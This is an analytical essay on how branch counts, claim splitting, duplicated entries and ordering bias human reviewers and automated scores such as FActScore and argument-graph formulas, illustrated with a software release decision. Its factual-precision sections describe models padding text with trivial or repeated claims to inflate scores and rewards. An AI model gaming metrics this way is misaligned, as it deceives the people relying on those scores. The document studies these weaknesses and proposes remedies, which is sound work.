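Mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, did somewhat better than the students. The 13 who saw the full tree assigned 6.0% to "all other problems", and the 16 who saw the first pruned tree assigned 21.5%, when the correct figure was 44.1%. The mechanics therefore moved about 41% of the missing share to the right place, compared with 16% for the students, and left the rest in the wrong branches. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh, although both groups of mechanics were small.

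Experts also draw incomplete trees without meaning to mislead. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. A tree with a separate branch for each cooling system could look thorough and still omit that fire.

### More detail and more branches

Fischhoff and colleagues also divided the tree into different numbers of branches, from four to eight. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects on people's judgements. But when they split one branch into two, people saw that part of the problem as more important.

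The contrast suggests that readers respond more to the number of branches they have to judge than to how much text is under each one. In the release map, a long list of test results under the single heading "testing" would then do little to persuade readers. Splitting the heading into "automated testing" and "manual testing" could persuade them more, even if the evidence is the same. Formulas that calculate a score from a map can have a similar weakness.

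### Why readers correct too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations for the car results:

- Availability: people judge a cause to be likely when examples come easily to mind, and few come to mind for a branch that isn't there.
- Ambiguity: the borders between branches are vague, so a reader who can't find the ignition branch may count a loose wire as a battery problem.
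- Credibility: readers assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important.

To separate these, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was. They also separately observed people generating causes of a fault, which isolated the effect of availability.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the missing causes don't come to mind, a prompt to think of some should help. If the borders between branches are vague, the author needs to define the branches. If readers trust the author too much, they need to know how the author chose what to include.

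Other studies give some support to the availability explanation. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports an experiment in which pruning biased people less if they knew more about the subject, though even they did not fully correct for it. Knowledgeable people can presumably think of more of the missing causes. But they may also be better at deciding where a loose wire belongs, so the result does not rule out ambiguity. Enke's results on hidden numbers also fit availability.

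### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler generalize from results like these. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities.

The theory gives every description a level of support, written s, which measures how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

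P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also has an unpacking rule. To unpack a description is to replace it with a list of the possibilities it covers. If A₁ to Aₙ are separate possibilities that together make up A, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ)

so unpacking a description can increase its support but not reduce it. For example, people give a higher probability to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to "homicide", although every homicide is one or the other. The list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or draw more attention to those they already had in mind.

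Suppose a manager is judging whether a release will fail or be safe. "Failure" has a support of 1 and "safe" has a support of 3, so the judged risk is

1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

The author of the map then replaces "failure" with "failure through data loss, a security hole, an overload or any other cause", and its support rises to 2. The judged risk becomes

2 / (2 + 3) = 40%

The manager has learned nothing new about the software, and the theory can't tell us which figure is correct because it describes how people judge. Only evidence about actual releases could show which description leads to the better forecast.

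### Physicians and auditors

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested these ideas on doctors. They gave 59 hospital physicians at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the physicians divided a total probability of 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half did the same with a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

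Those three conditions belong under "none of the above" in the short list, so the totals should have matched. Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while those with the long list gave the three conditions and "none of the above" a combined 69%. Physicians with the short list also rated gastroenteritis, the milder explanation that appeared in both lists, almost twice as likely as those with the long list did (31% versus 16%).

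The next test did not depend on memory. The researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and each physician judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
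| Total | 164% |

The outcomes cover every possibility without overlap, so the figures should add up to 100%. They added up to more, apparently because the named outcome drew attention away from the other three. Forgetfulness can't explain the excess, because no physician needs a reminder that a patient might live for five years.

Suppose each outcome has a support of 1 when someone names it, but the three unnamed outcomes together have a support of 2 instead of 3. By the formula, each group then gives its own outcome a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%, and the four judgements add up to about 133%.

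When there are only two possible outcomes, each is the other's only alternative, so under the formula the two judgements add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues checked this with 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the same patient would survive his hospital stay, and their average was 78%. The other half judged the chance that he would die, and their average was 21%. The total of 99% is evidence against the simpler explanation that people overrate whatever they are asked about.

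The physicians may have taken the question itself as a hint that the outcome was likely, which is close to the credibility explanation for the car results. The researchers reply that the Tel Aviv physicians knew their colleagues were judging other outcomes, which should have weakened any such hint.

Unpacking a general category into specific possibilities changed decisions as well as probability estimates. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever, a headache and a long history of lupus, an immune disease. One version of the text said that many diagnoses were possible, including sinusitis, while the other named sinusitis and four more serious conditions. Of the students who read the short version, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

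*Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) reports a similar effect among experienced staff of large international accounting firms, who read about an audit client and judged how likely various events were. When the researchers split one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing, its judged likelihood more than doubled. Factors specific to the task also affected the results, so a designer can't assume the effect will always be this large.

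### When a longer list lowers the judgement

Later experiments contradict the unpacking rule. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 first-year students short descriptions of people and things. One described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets".

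All three questions have the same meaning. Across the descriptions, answers averaged 56.2 out of 100 when the question named no example, 57.3 when it named a typical one, such as tarantulas, and 44.6 when it named an atypical one, such as horses. Reminding students of the examples beforehand had no effect. Students who first memorised a list of words that included the examples, and then answered the question that named no example, averaged about 55 whether the examples were typical or atypical.

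The researchers think people already have typical cases in mind when they read a general description, so naming one adds nothing, but naming an odd case makes them judge something that seems unlikely. Their analysis covered only seven descriptions, so the size of the drop may depend on the examples they chose. However, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. Rottenstreich had worked with Tversky on extending support theory. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, also describe conditions in which people's probabilities for the parts add up to less than 100%.

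Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that lists raise judgements of likelihood in some studies and lower them in others because people combine support for the listed possibilities in different ways. When people think about how often things happen, they may add up the possibilities, so a longer list makes the event seem more likely. When they think about how well each possibility fits a description, they may take something like an average, so a poor fit lowers the result. For example, a manager who asks how often releases fail may add up the listed causes, while one who asks whether this careful team's release looks like a failure may average them.

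Giving a probability for each branch can also reverse the effect. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. Some also read the names of seven types of flea that could transmit it, and others read the names with a probability for each, such as 8%. Karmarkar and Kupor expected the names alone to raise the perceived risk, as in earlier research. Across their thirteen experiments, giving the probability of each cause lowered the perceived risk, even when people had also seen the correct total. In some cases, adding an unlikely cause made the outcome seem less likely even though it raised the true probability.

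Claim-evidence records often have a field for a number beside every entry. An author who lists seven ways a release could fail, each with a risk of a few per cent, discloses more than one who writes "some risk of failure", but a manager reading the record may come away less worried.

### A detailed case for release and a single node for risks

Consider a map for the release decision that gives the case in favour six branches, covering the tests, the trial users, the security review and so on. Its case against is a single node that reads "possible technical risks". Every node is accurate, and the map passes the format check. If the support theory example applies, and listing the reasons for release also doubles their support from 3 to 6, the manager's probability that the release is safe depends on how the author divides each side:

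| | Risks in one node (support 1) | Risks listed by cause (support 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Case for release in one node (support 3) | 75% | 60% |
| Case for release listed by reason (support 6) | 86% | 75% |

The author can therefore move the manager between 60% and 86% without adding or removing any evidence, a residual influence of 26 percentage points. Doubling is an assumption, but it is plausible. In the Stanford survey, naming three more diagnoses raised the odds of that group of conditions from even to about 2.2 to 1, and in support theory those odds are the ratio of the two sides' support.

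The car study suggests two further effects. A manager who wonders what else could go wrong may not notice how much the label "possible technical risks" leaves out, just as the students hardly noticed the missing branches. And if the map names one or two risks, the manager may give them the weight that belongs to the others as well. The manager might then spend the meeting on a slow login page without examining the risk of data loss, which is grouped under "other".

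These are predictions, because none of the experiments used an argument map. Dividing 100 car failures among their causes is simpler than weighing arguments for and against a claim, as a reviewer does. The physicians' task is probably the closest to a reviewer's, because they had to judge one case from a short written list.

### Equal depth on both sides

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of specificity, and to break down the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis before settling on it. For an argument map, this would mean giving the cases for and against the same number of levels and about the same number of branches. A simple program can count both, so the rule is easy to enforce. In the table above, following the rule moves the manager from 86% back to 75%.

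The table makes equal depth look like a more reliable correction than it is, because the effects of listing cancel only when it raises support for both sides by the same proportion. If the manager had already thought of most of the risks, listing them might raise their support from 1 to only 1.2. With support for release still at 6, the manager would be 83% sure that the release was safe, so equal depth would have corrected very little.

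An author can also satisfy the rule with unlikely risks. In the study with Sarah and the pets, naming an atypical example lowered the average judgement from 56.2 to 44.6, which in terms of the formula means that support fell by about 37%. If a list of odd risks, such as a clock error on leap days, had the same effect here, the support for failure would drop from 1 to 0.63. The manager would then be about 90% sure that the release was safe:

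6 / (6 + 0.63) = 90%

This is higher than the 86% from the lopsided map, so a symmetrical map could mislead the manager more than one with a single node for risks.

Requiring branches to have equal depth can also distort an honest map, much as requiring equal numbers of items can distort a list. An author who has only one real danger to report but must fill six branches will pad the risks or split the danger into pieces. The larger map also takes longer to read.

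A better rule would fix the headings as well as their number. Someone other than the author could take them from the causes of earlier failed releases, which would keep common risks on the map and prevent the author from choosing only unusual ones. Given what Karmarkar and Kupor found, the map should leave out separate percentages for each cause unless the manager needs them. Headings taken from past failures would not cover a new kind of fault, so the map still needs a branch for all other problems. Readers give that branch too little weight, so it should show what share of past failures fell outside the named headings. An organisation can supply that figure only if it has recorded why its releases failed.

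## How does dividing or repeating claims change a computed score?

People often give part of a case more weight when its author splits it into several entries. Software that calculates a score from a record can have the same weakness, and it is easier to exploit in software because anyone who knows the formula can work out in advance how much an extra entry will change the score. Two examples of such scores are the share of a text's claims that are true and the strength of a claim in an argument map.

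### Factual precision

Factual precision is the share of the claims in a text that a trusted source supports. FActScore, a widely used tool, has a language model break the text into short claims, checks each one against Wikipedia, and reports the percentage that pass. Checking claims separately gives a long text partial credit and shows where its errors are.

Suppose an AI system writes a release report with ten claims, and the team's logs support six of them. The report's factual precision is 6/10 = 60%. The system then adds ten claims that nobody would dispute, such as "the software has a version number", and the score becomes

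(6 + 10) / (10 + 10) = 80%

With thirty such claims it would reach 36/40 = 90%, although the report would still contain the same four false claims.

An author who controls the entries can raise the score even further without adding new content. If the author splits each of the six true claims in two and joins the four false ones into one entry, twelve of the thirteen entries are true, and the score is 92%.

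Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easily a model can learn to pad its writing. They point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They wrote a few sample biographies full of obvious or repeated facts, then trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to imitate the style.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
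|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 easily outscored a better model's normal biographies by stating the obvious. Repetition helped GPT-2 less, probably because a model needs at least one correct fact about a person to repeat. In another test, the researchers made about half of the correct claims in some biographies false and then added padding. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

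The last column of the table shows their remedy, Core, which selects claims before the tool checks them. Core first gives each claim a weight:

weight = −log P(claim, given a list of obvious facts)

For biographies, the list contains statements such as "this person exists". A claim that follows from the list has a probability close to 1 and a weight close to 0, so it drops out. With logarithms to base 2, a claim with a probability of 1/8 has a weight of 3. Core then picks the claims with the largest total weight, on the condition that no chosen claim implies another. "The tests passed" and "the tests passed on Monday" can't both count, and Core usually keeps the second because it is more specific.

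If Core recognised all ten trivial claims in the release report, the score would return to 60%. After Core filtered the claims, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the originals. But filtering also lowers the scores of honest texts. Under a similar tool, the score for Mistral's normal answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Core relies on other models to judge which claims are obvious and which imply others, and Jiang and colleagues do not promise that it stops every trick.

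### Padding in newer systems

Developers also use factual precision to train models, which makes its weaknesses more important. The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) includes the term

supported claims / (all claims + 1)

The 1 added to the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also gives longer texts higher scores. A text with three supported claims out of four scores 3/5 = 0.60, while one with thirty out of forty scores 30/41 = 0.73, although both have a precision of 75%. Other terms in the formula reward detail and relevance.

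Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a small model with this method and four others. When they asked one version for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it responded that it had no information, then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the factuality term. They use the term "filler" for true claims like these that don't address the request.

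The reward rose with the amount of filler, but the study doesn't show that training on this reward taught the model to write more filler. Filler appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, and the rate ranged from 36% to 46% across all the models that gave long answers. The retraining was also only about a tenth as long as the original.

The evaluation tool VeriScore is newer than FActScore but still counts irrelevant and repeated claims toward its score. When Amatya and colleagues used a filter to remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the filter also removed many relevant claims. In a check of 300 claims, 99% of those it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant.

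*Eat Your Precision* (2026) defines precision more strictly, counting a statement only if it is both correct and necessary. If the ten trivial claims in the release report are unnecessary and the six original true ones are necessary, the padded report scores 6/20 = 30%. Core would only cancel the benefit of padding, while this rule makes padding lower the score. However, whoever decides which claims are necessary gains some control over the score.

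Precision also doesn't detect omissions, since a report with one true claim scores 100%. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the model with the highest precision on biographies averaged fewer than one claim per answer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore adds a score for recall, the share of the important facts that the text covers. Its list of facts comes from documents retrieved for the question, so the recall score doesn't penalize a text for omitting facts that the search missed.

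### The same text in different pieces

Even without padding, a score depends on how the tool divides the text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and a philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic. As a single claim, the sentence is false and scores 0%. Divided into "French mathematician" and "philosopher and food critic", it still scores 0%. Divided into four claims, one for each description, it scores 50%.

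The researchers had twelve language models each write biographies of 500 people, then divided the text into claims in seven different ways. The average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending only on how the text was divided. For GPT-4's biographies, it ranged from 35.6% to 56.1%.

Most of that spread comes from one bad method, which used a grammar parser and turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". The original sentences did not support 14% of the claims it produced. The other six methods averaged only between 33.0% and 35.3%. The choice of method can still change a ranking, since GPT-4 came first under those six methods but third under the parser.

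Finer division did not raise the score by itself. The finest method produced 43.5 claims per biography and the coarsest 20.2, yet both gave an average score of 33.0%. Splitting raises the score when it adds more entries from the true content than from the false content. An author who wants a high score can divide a record this way, though none of these methods was designed to do so.

One remedy is to take the division away from the author and give it to a standard tool. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, trained a small model for this purpose and rewarded it for three qualities:

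- Completeness: the pieces together cover the original text.
- Correctness: each piece follows from the original text.
- Semantic entropy: the pieces do not repeat one another.

To measure repetition, Huang groups pieces that imply one another and calculates −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the pieces. With base-2 logarithms, four distinct pieces score 2. If three of the four are paraphrases of one another, the score falls to 0.81.

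A standard tool stops an author from splitting only the favourable entries, but the author still writes the text that the tool divides. The tool gets five claims from "It runs on Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and iOS" but only one from "it is secure". Its output may also be inconsistent. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Completeness here means only that the claims cover the text, so a perfectly divided report can still leave out the crash.

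### Quantitative argument graphs

A quantitative argument graph is an argument map in which each argument has a base score from 0 to 1 for how strong it seems on its own. A formula then adjusts that score for the arguments that support or attack it.

Developers now combine these graphs with language models. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) used this combination to check claims. In *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), several models debate a question, and the system turns the debate into graphs and compares the strengths of the competing answers. On a test of common misconceptions, it was 88.2% accurate, compared with 82.6% for a single model with a similar prompt.

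ARGORA's default formula is DF-QuAD, which *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) counts among the two most popular. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets it out in full. The first step combines the strengths of all the supporters, s₁ to sₙ:

support = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

The same formula combines the attackers into a single number, "attack". The second step moves the base score up or down. If support is larger than attack,

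strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)

If attack is larger,

strength = base − base × (attack − support)

If they are equal, the base score stays as it is.

Suppose the claim "this software version is ready to release" has a base score of 0.5 and one supporter with a strength of 0.5. Support is then 0.5, and the claim's strength is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Now suppose the author enters the same supporter three times in different words. Support becomes 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and the strength becomes

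0.5 + 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.9375

or about 0.94. Copies can also outweigh a genuine objection. One supporter and one attacker of equal strength leave the claim at 0.5, but three copies of the supporter raise it to about 0.69.

This happens because the first step is the standard formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, and copies of an argument are not independent. Dividing an argument causes the same problem unless each part gets a lower score. Three parts would each need a strength of about 0.21 to have the same combined effect as one argument of strength 0.5. When a model scores each part separately, nothing makes it lower the scores that far.

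*Argumentative Large Language Models* includes a proof that raising a supporter's base score never lowers the strength of the claim it supports. This helps people correct a graph, because their changes have predictable effects. But it also means that an author can pad a graph with copies of a supporter without lowering the claim's strength. Under DF-QuAD, a supporter with a strength of 0 has no effect, so adding a copy is equivalent to raising the copy's score from 0.

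Other formulas handle copies differently. Quadratic energy, which *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes alongside DF-QuAD, adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. In the same example, one supporter gives a strength of 0.60 and three copies of it give about 0.85. The debate-ranking formula in *GRASP* also adds up attackers, so a second copy of an unanswered, full-weight attacker would lower an argument's strength from 0.5 to 0.33.

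*Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes a "max-based" formula that gives more weight to the quality of attackers than to their number. If only the strongest attacker counts, repeating an attack doesn't change the score. But three separate serious faults then lower the score no more than the worst of them alone, so this would be a poor rule for deciding whether to release software.

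### One item counted three times

The same error is easy to see in odds. Suppose the release record contains these entries:

- "The full test suite passed."
- "Automated checks found no failures."
- "The build dashboard is green."

All three describe one test run, which has a likelihood ratio of 2. From even odds, it should move the manager to 2 to 1, or 67%. A manager or program that treats the entries as independent gets

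1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

which is odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. Every entry is true, and each can cite a different page as its source.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs evidence about consciousness in AI systems, illustrates double counting with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A man doubts a story in his newspaper, so he buys a second copy to check it. He learns nothing from the second copy. He would learn something from a different newspaper that relied on the same news agency, but less than from an independent report.

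Most entries in a real record are probably like the second newspaper. For example, two testers may work separately but use the same faulty test data. A scoring rule therefore has to specify whether a related entry counts and how much it adds.

### Removing entries that look alike

The ARGORA paper reports that near-duplicates can push arguments' strengths towards the maximum, so the system tries to keep them out of its graphs. It converts each proposed argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with the arguments already at the level above. It drops any argument whose similarity exceeds a threshold, then applies the same test to arguments attached to the same parent. If every candidate fails the first test, it keeps the least similar one.

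This would catch an author who only rephrases a sentence. It could miss the three entries about the test run, which use different words and seem to describe different things. It could also remove evidence that should count. "The app crashed when customer A opened a file" and "the app crashed when customer B opened a file" are almost identical, but the second report makes it less likely that the first crash was a fluke. Lowering the threshold removes more disguised copies but also more independent evidence, so no setting solves both problems.

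### Merging entries with a common origin

Another approach is to record where each item came from and count each origin once. This would handle the three test entries correctly, because they all come from the same run. But items from one source can carry separate information, and merging those items discards evidence.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the size of this effect. In their model, two sources each produce three reports about a yes-or-no question, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. Dependence is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source, ranging from 0 (the reports are independent) to 1 (they always agree).

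They compared three simple rules with the exact answer. Each rule's error is the average squared difference between the probability it gives and the correct one.

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Error if every report counts fully | Error if only each source's first report counts | Error if each source's majority counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 reports | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
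| 0.3 | 1.70 reports | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 reports | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1 report | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

For a claim that starts at even odds, three agreeing reports from one source should raise the probability to 86% if they are independent, 74% if their dependence is 0.3, and 65% if they are copies. A rule that counts the three reports as one gives 65% in all three cases.

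At a dependence of 0.3, ignoring the shared source does less harm than keeping only the first report. Taking the majority view within each source works better than either. This suggests that a program that merges entries should use all of them to decide what the group shows.

An instruction to count each source once can make a language model less accurate. Two leading models had weighed the reports almost perfectly but did worse after receiving it, except when the reports were copies.

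A more precise remedy is to discount related entries. For measurements with normally distributed errors, Shao and colleagues cite a standard formula under which k items with correlation ρ are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Three items with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 3/1.6 = 1.875. That is a little more than the 1.70 in the table, because yes-or-no reports behave differently, but it is much closer than either 1 or 3.

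The correlation is hard to find. Shao and colleagues knew it because they built the model, but a release manager would have to guess. The Digital Consciousness Model treats its indicators as independent, although its designers considered this unrealistic. Modelling the correlations would have been much harder, and the extra parameters could have caused overfitting. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that reliable aggregation requires information about provenance and dependence as well as source labels. A schema can require an "origin" field, but a format check won't show whether "test log", "automated checks" and "dashboard" all refer to the same thing.

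Merging also gives a slanted author another way to influence the score. Suppose the evidence consists of the test run, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and three independent crash reports, each with a ratio of 1/2. The correct odds are

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

or a probability of 20% that the version is ready. The author lists the test run three times and merges the crash reports into one entry called "customer complaints", which the program counts as a single item with a ratio of 1/2. The odds become

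2³ × 1/2 = 4

or 80%. The author hasn't invented or left out any evidence.

To prevent this, someone other than the author has to decide which entries belong together, using the same rule for both sides. Software can help by assigning each test run an identifier that every entry about it must carry. Crash reports are harder to group because three customers may have found three different faults or the same one, and an engineer may have to investigate to find out which.

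## Does the order of the entries matter?

Suppose an engineer has merged the related entries in the release record, and everyone accepts the resulting list. The author still has to decide what order to put the entries in. Under Bayes' rule the order makes no difference, because the likelihood ratios multiply to the same odds regardless. Human reviewers often depart from this rule, and so do some AI judges.

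### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published an influential account of order effects in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person reads an item, adjusts their current belief, and starts from the new belief when reading the next item:

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the item − reference point)

In the version for judging whether a claim is true, the reference point is 0. The weight is the old belief if the item counts against the claim, and 1 minus the old belief if the item favours it. If strength is written as a positive number for both kinds of item, the formula becomes

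item for the claim: new belief = old belief + (1 − old belief) × strength

item against the claim: new belief = old belief − old belief × strength

The same objection therefore weakens a confident belief more than a doubtful one. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) calls this a contrast or surprise effect. The formulas assume that the person reacts to each item as strongly as the model allows, which is called full sensitivity.

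Take a manager who starts at 0.5 and reads one item for the claim and one against, each with a strength of 0.6. If the favourable item comes first, the belief goes to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and then to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32

If the unfavourable item comes first, it goes to

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, and then to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

The manager ends at 32% or 68% after reading the same two items, depending on which comes last. Psychologists call this a recency effect because the later item counts for more. The opposite, where the earlier item counts for more, is a primacy effect.

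The gap between the two orders equals the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the starting belief. A manager with half the sensitivity would show a gap of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If every item favours the claim, there is no gap, because each item multiplies the remaining doubt by a fixed fraction, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result.

The model sometimes predicts primacy instead of recency. It does so when people give a single answer at the end and the items are few and simple, because people start from the first item and adjust once for all the rest. With complex items, it predicts recency even when people answer only at the end, because they have to take in the items one at a time. Very long series push the result towards primacy. A manager reading a dozen technical entries is probably in the complex case, but one who skims them may not be.

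### The whole pool in four orders

The twelve items in the evidence pool together support a belief of 50%. Each has a strength of 1/3 in the model, since one favourable item moves an undecided manager from 50% to 67%. With equal strengths, the model works like a weighted vote in which the last entry supplies 1/3 of the final belief, the one before it 2/9, and the first only 0.4%.

| Order of the twelve entries | Final belief that the version is ready |
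|---|---|
| Six for, then six against | 8% |
| Six against, then six for | 92% |
| Alternating, with an item against at the end | 40% |
| Alternating, with an item for at the end | 60% |

This record omits nothing and has equal numbers on each side, yet its author could still move a manager by 84 points if the manager follows the model. I doubt that real readers are this extreme, since they would have to almost forget the top half of the page. The comparison between the rows is more useful than the percentages. Many templates put all the strengths in one block and all the weaknesses in another, which is the arrangement with the largest predicted effect.

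### What experiments on people found

*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (Trueblood and Busemeyer, 2012) describes a 1998 experiment in which 315 physicians judged how likely it was that a woman had an infection. Her history and physical examination suggested an infection, but her laboratory results made one less likely.

| Order | At the start | After the first item | After both |
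|---|---|---|---|
| History, then laboratory results | 67% | 78% | 51% |
| Laboratory results, then history | 67% | 44% | 59% |

The later item again counted for more, and the physicians' final answers differed by 8 points. The belief-adjustment model fits these figures fairly well. If we estimate each item's strength from the first step in each order (about 1/3 for both), the model predicts final answers of 51% and 63%.

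Trueblood and Busemeyer also found a recency effect in their own experiment. They asked 113 students how likely various events were, for example that a school cafeteria would serve healthier food next month. The students learned that parents had been pressing for healthier menus and that the food budget had not changed. Whichever fact came second had more influence.

They agree with Hogarth and Einhorn that order matters but explain such results differently. In their model, thinking about one piece of evidence changes the point of view from which people judge the next. The model borrows its mathematics from quantum theory but makes no claim about the brain. It fitted data from a mock-jury experiment with 291 people better than the adding formula above. They also cite earlier work in which order effects were unrelated to how well people remembered the evidence, so letting a manager scroll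 back up may not be enough to remove the effect.

Training does not reliably prevent order effects. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency for conflicting evidence even after training meant to help participants understand the task. The effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, which is consistent with the product rule above. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants practised classifying planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, with feedback, but order still affected their beliefs. *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* reports the same for people who had correctly learned most of the relevant frequencies.

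However, the effect is not universal. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, found that order affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones, who responded to the client's preference instead. An organisation therefore can't assume that a senior reviewer will be less affected by order. Early information also sometimes has more influence than later information. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* gives the well-known example that people like someone more if a description lists their good traits before their bad ones.

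Showing the manager all the entries at once removes one cause of recency, the request for a new judgement after every item, and lets the manager compare entries directly. But people still read a table from top to bottom, and for complex material Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency even when people gave only one answer at the end. In the physician and student experiments, people answered after each item, so those results may overstate the effect of order in a table. To measure the difference, a designer would need to show the same record to some managers as a table and to others one entry at a time.

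### True statements that tell a false story

Order can also change what the entries mean. Suppose the error rate fell on Monday and the team installed a fix on Tuesday. A record that lists "The team installed a fix" and then "The error rate fell" contains two true statements, but a manager will probably conclude that the fix worked.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests whether software notices when reordering events makes an account misleading. In its example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The rearranged version puts the outing with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

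They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. For each one, GPT-4o mini split the summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list by a measured amount:

shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events

The easiest lies have a degree of 0.80 to 0.90, so their events run almost backwards, and the subtlest have a degree of 0.05 to 0.15. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, and was told that each event happened after everything already written. Two people checked 200 of these texts and judged that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the meaning.

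A detector scores how well a summary agrees with its source. Its benchmark result is the chance that it scores a correct summary higher than a lie, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | What it compares with the source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | Each fact separately | 50.45% |
| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.63% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | The whole text | 64.23% |
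| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | Each fact, and the order of events | 65.25% |

FActScore, the precision tool from the previous section, does no better than chance. A better language model would not fix this, because the tool discards the order before it checks anything. The result for whole-text comparison is less certain because it comes from small or older models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. It is weak evidence of how well today's far stronger models would do.

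DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptive facts, whose order doesn't matter, and combines three measurements:

score = E × (share of events that are true) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − E) × (share of descriptions that are true)

where E is the proportion of the facts that are events. Suppose the release record has three events and one description, all true, and one of the three pairs of events is in the wrong order. FActScore gives it 100%, while DoveScore gives

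0.75 × 1 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75

This improves on checking facts separately, but it scored only one point higher than simply asking GPT-4o mini, and it did slightly worse on the subtlest lies. The formula also gives every reversal the same weight. A record of twenty events has 190 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the event score by only about half a per cent, even if the swap reverses cause and effect.

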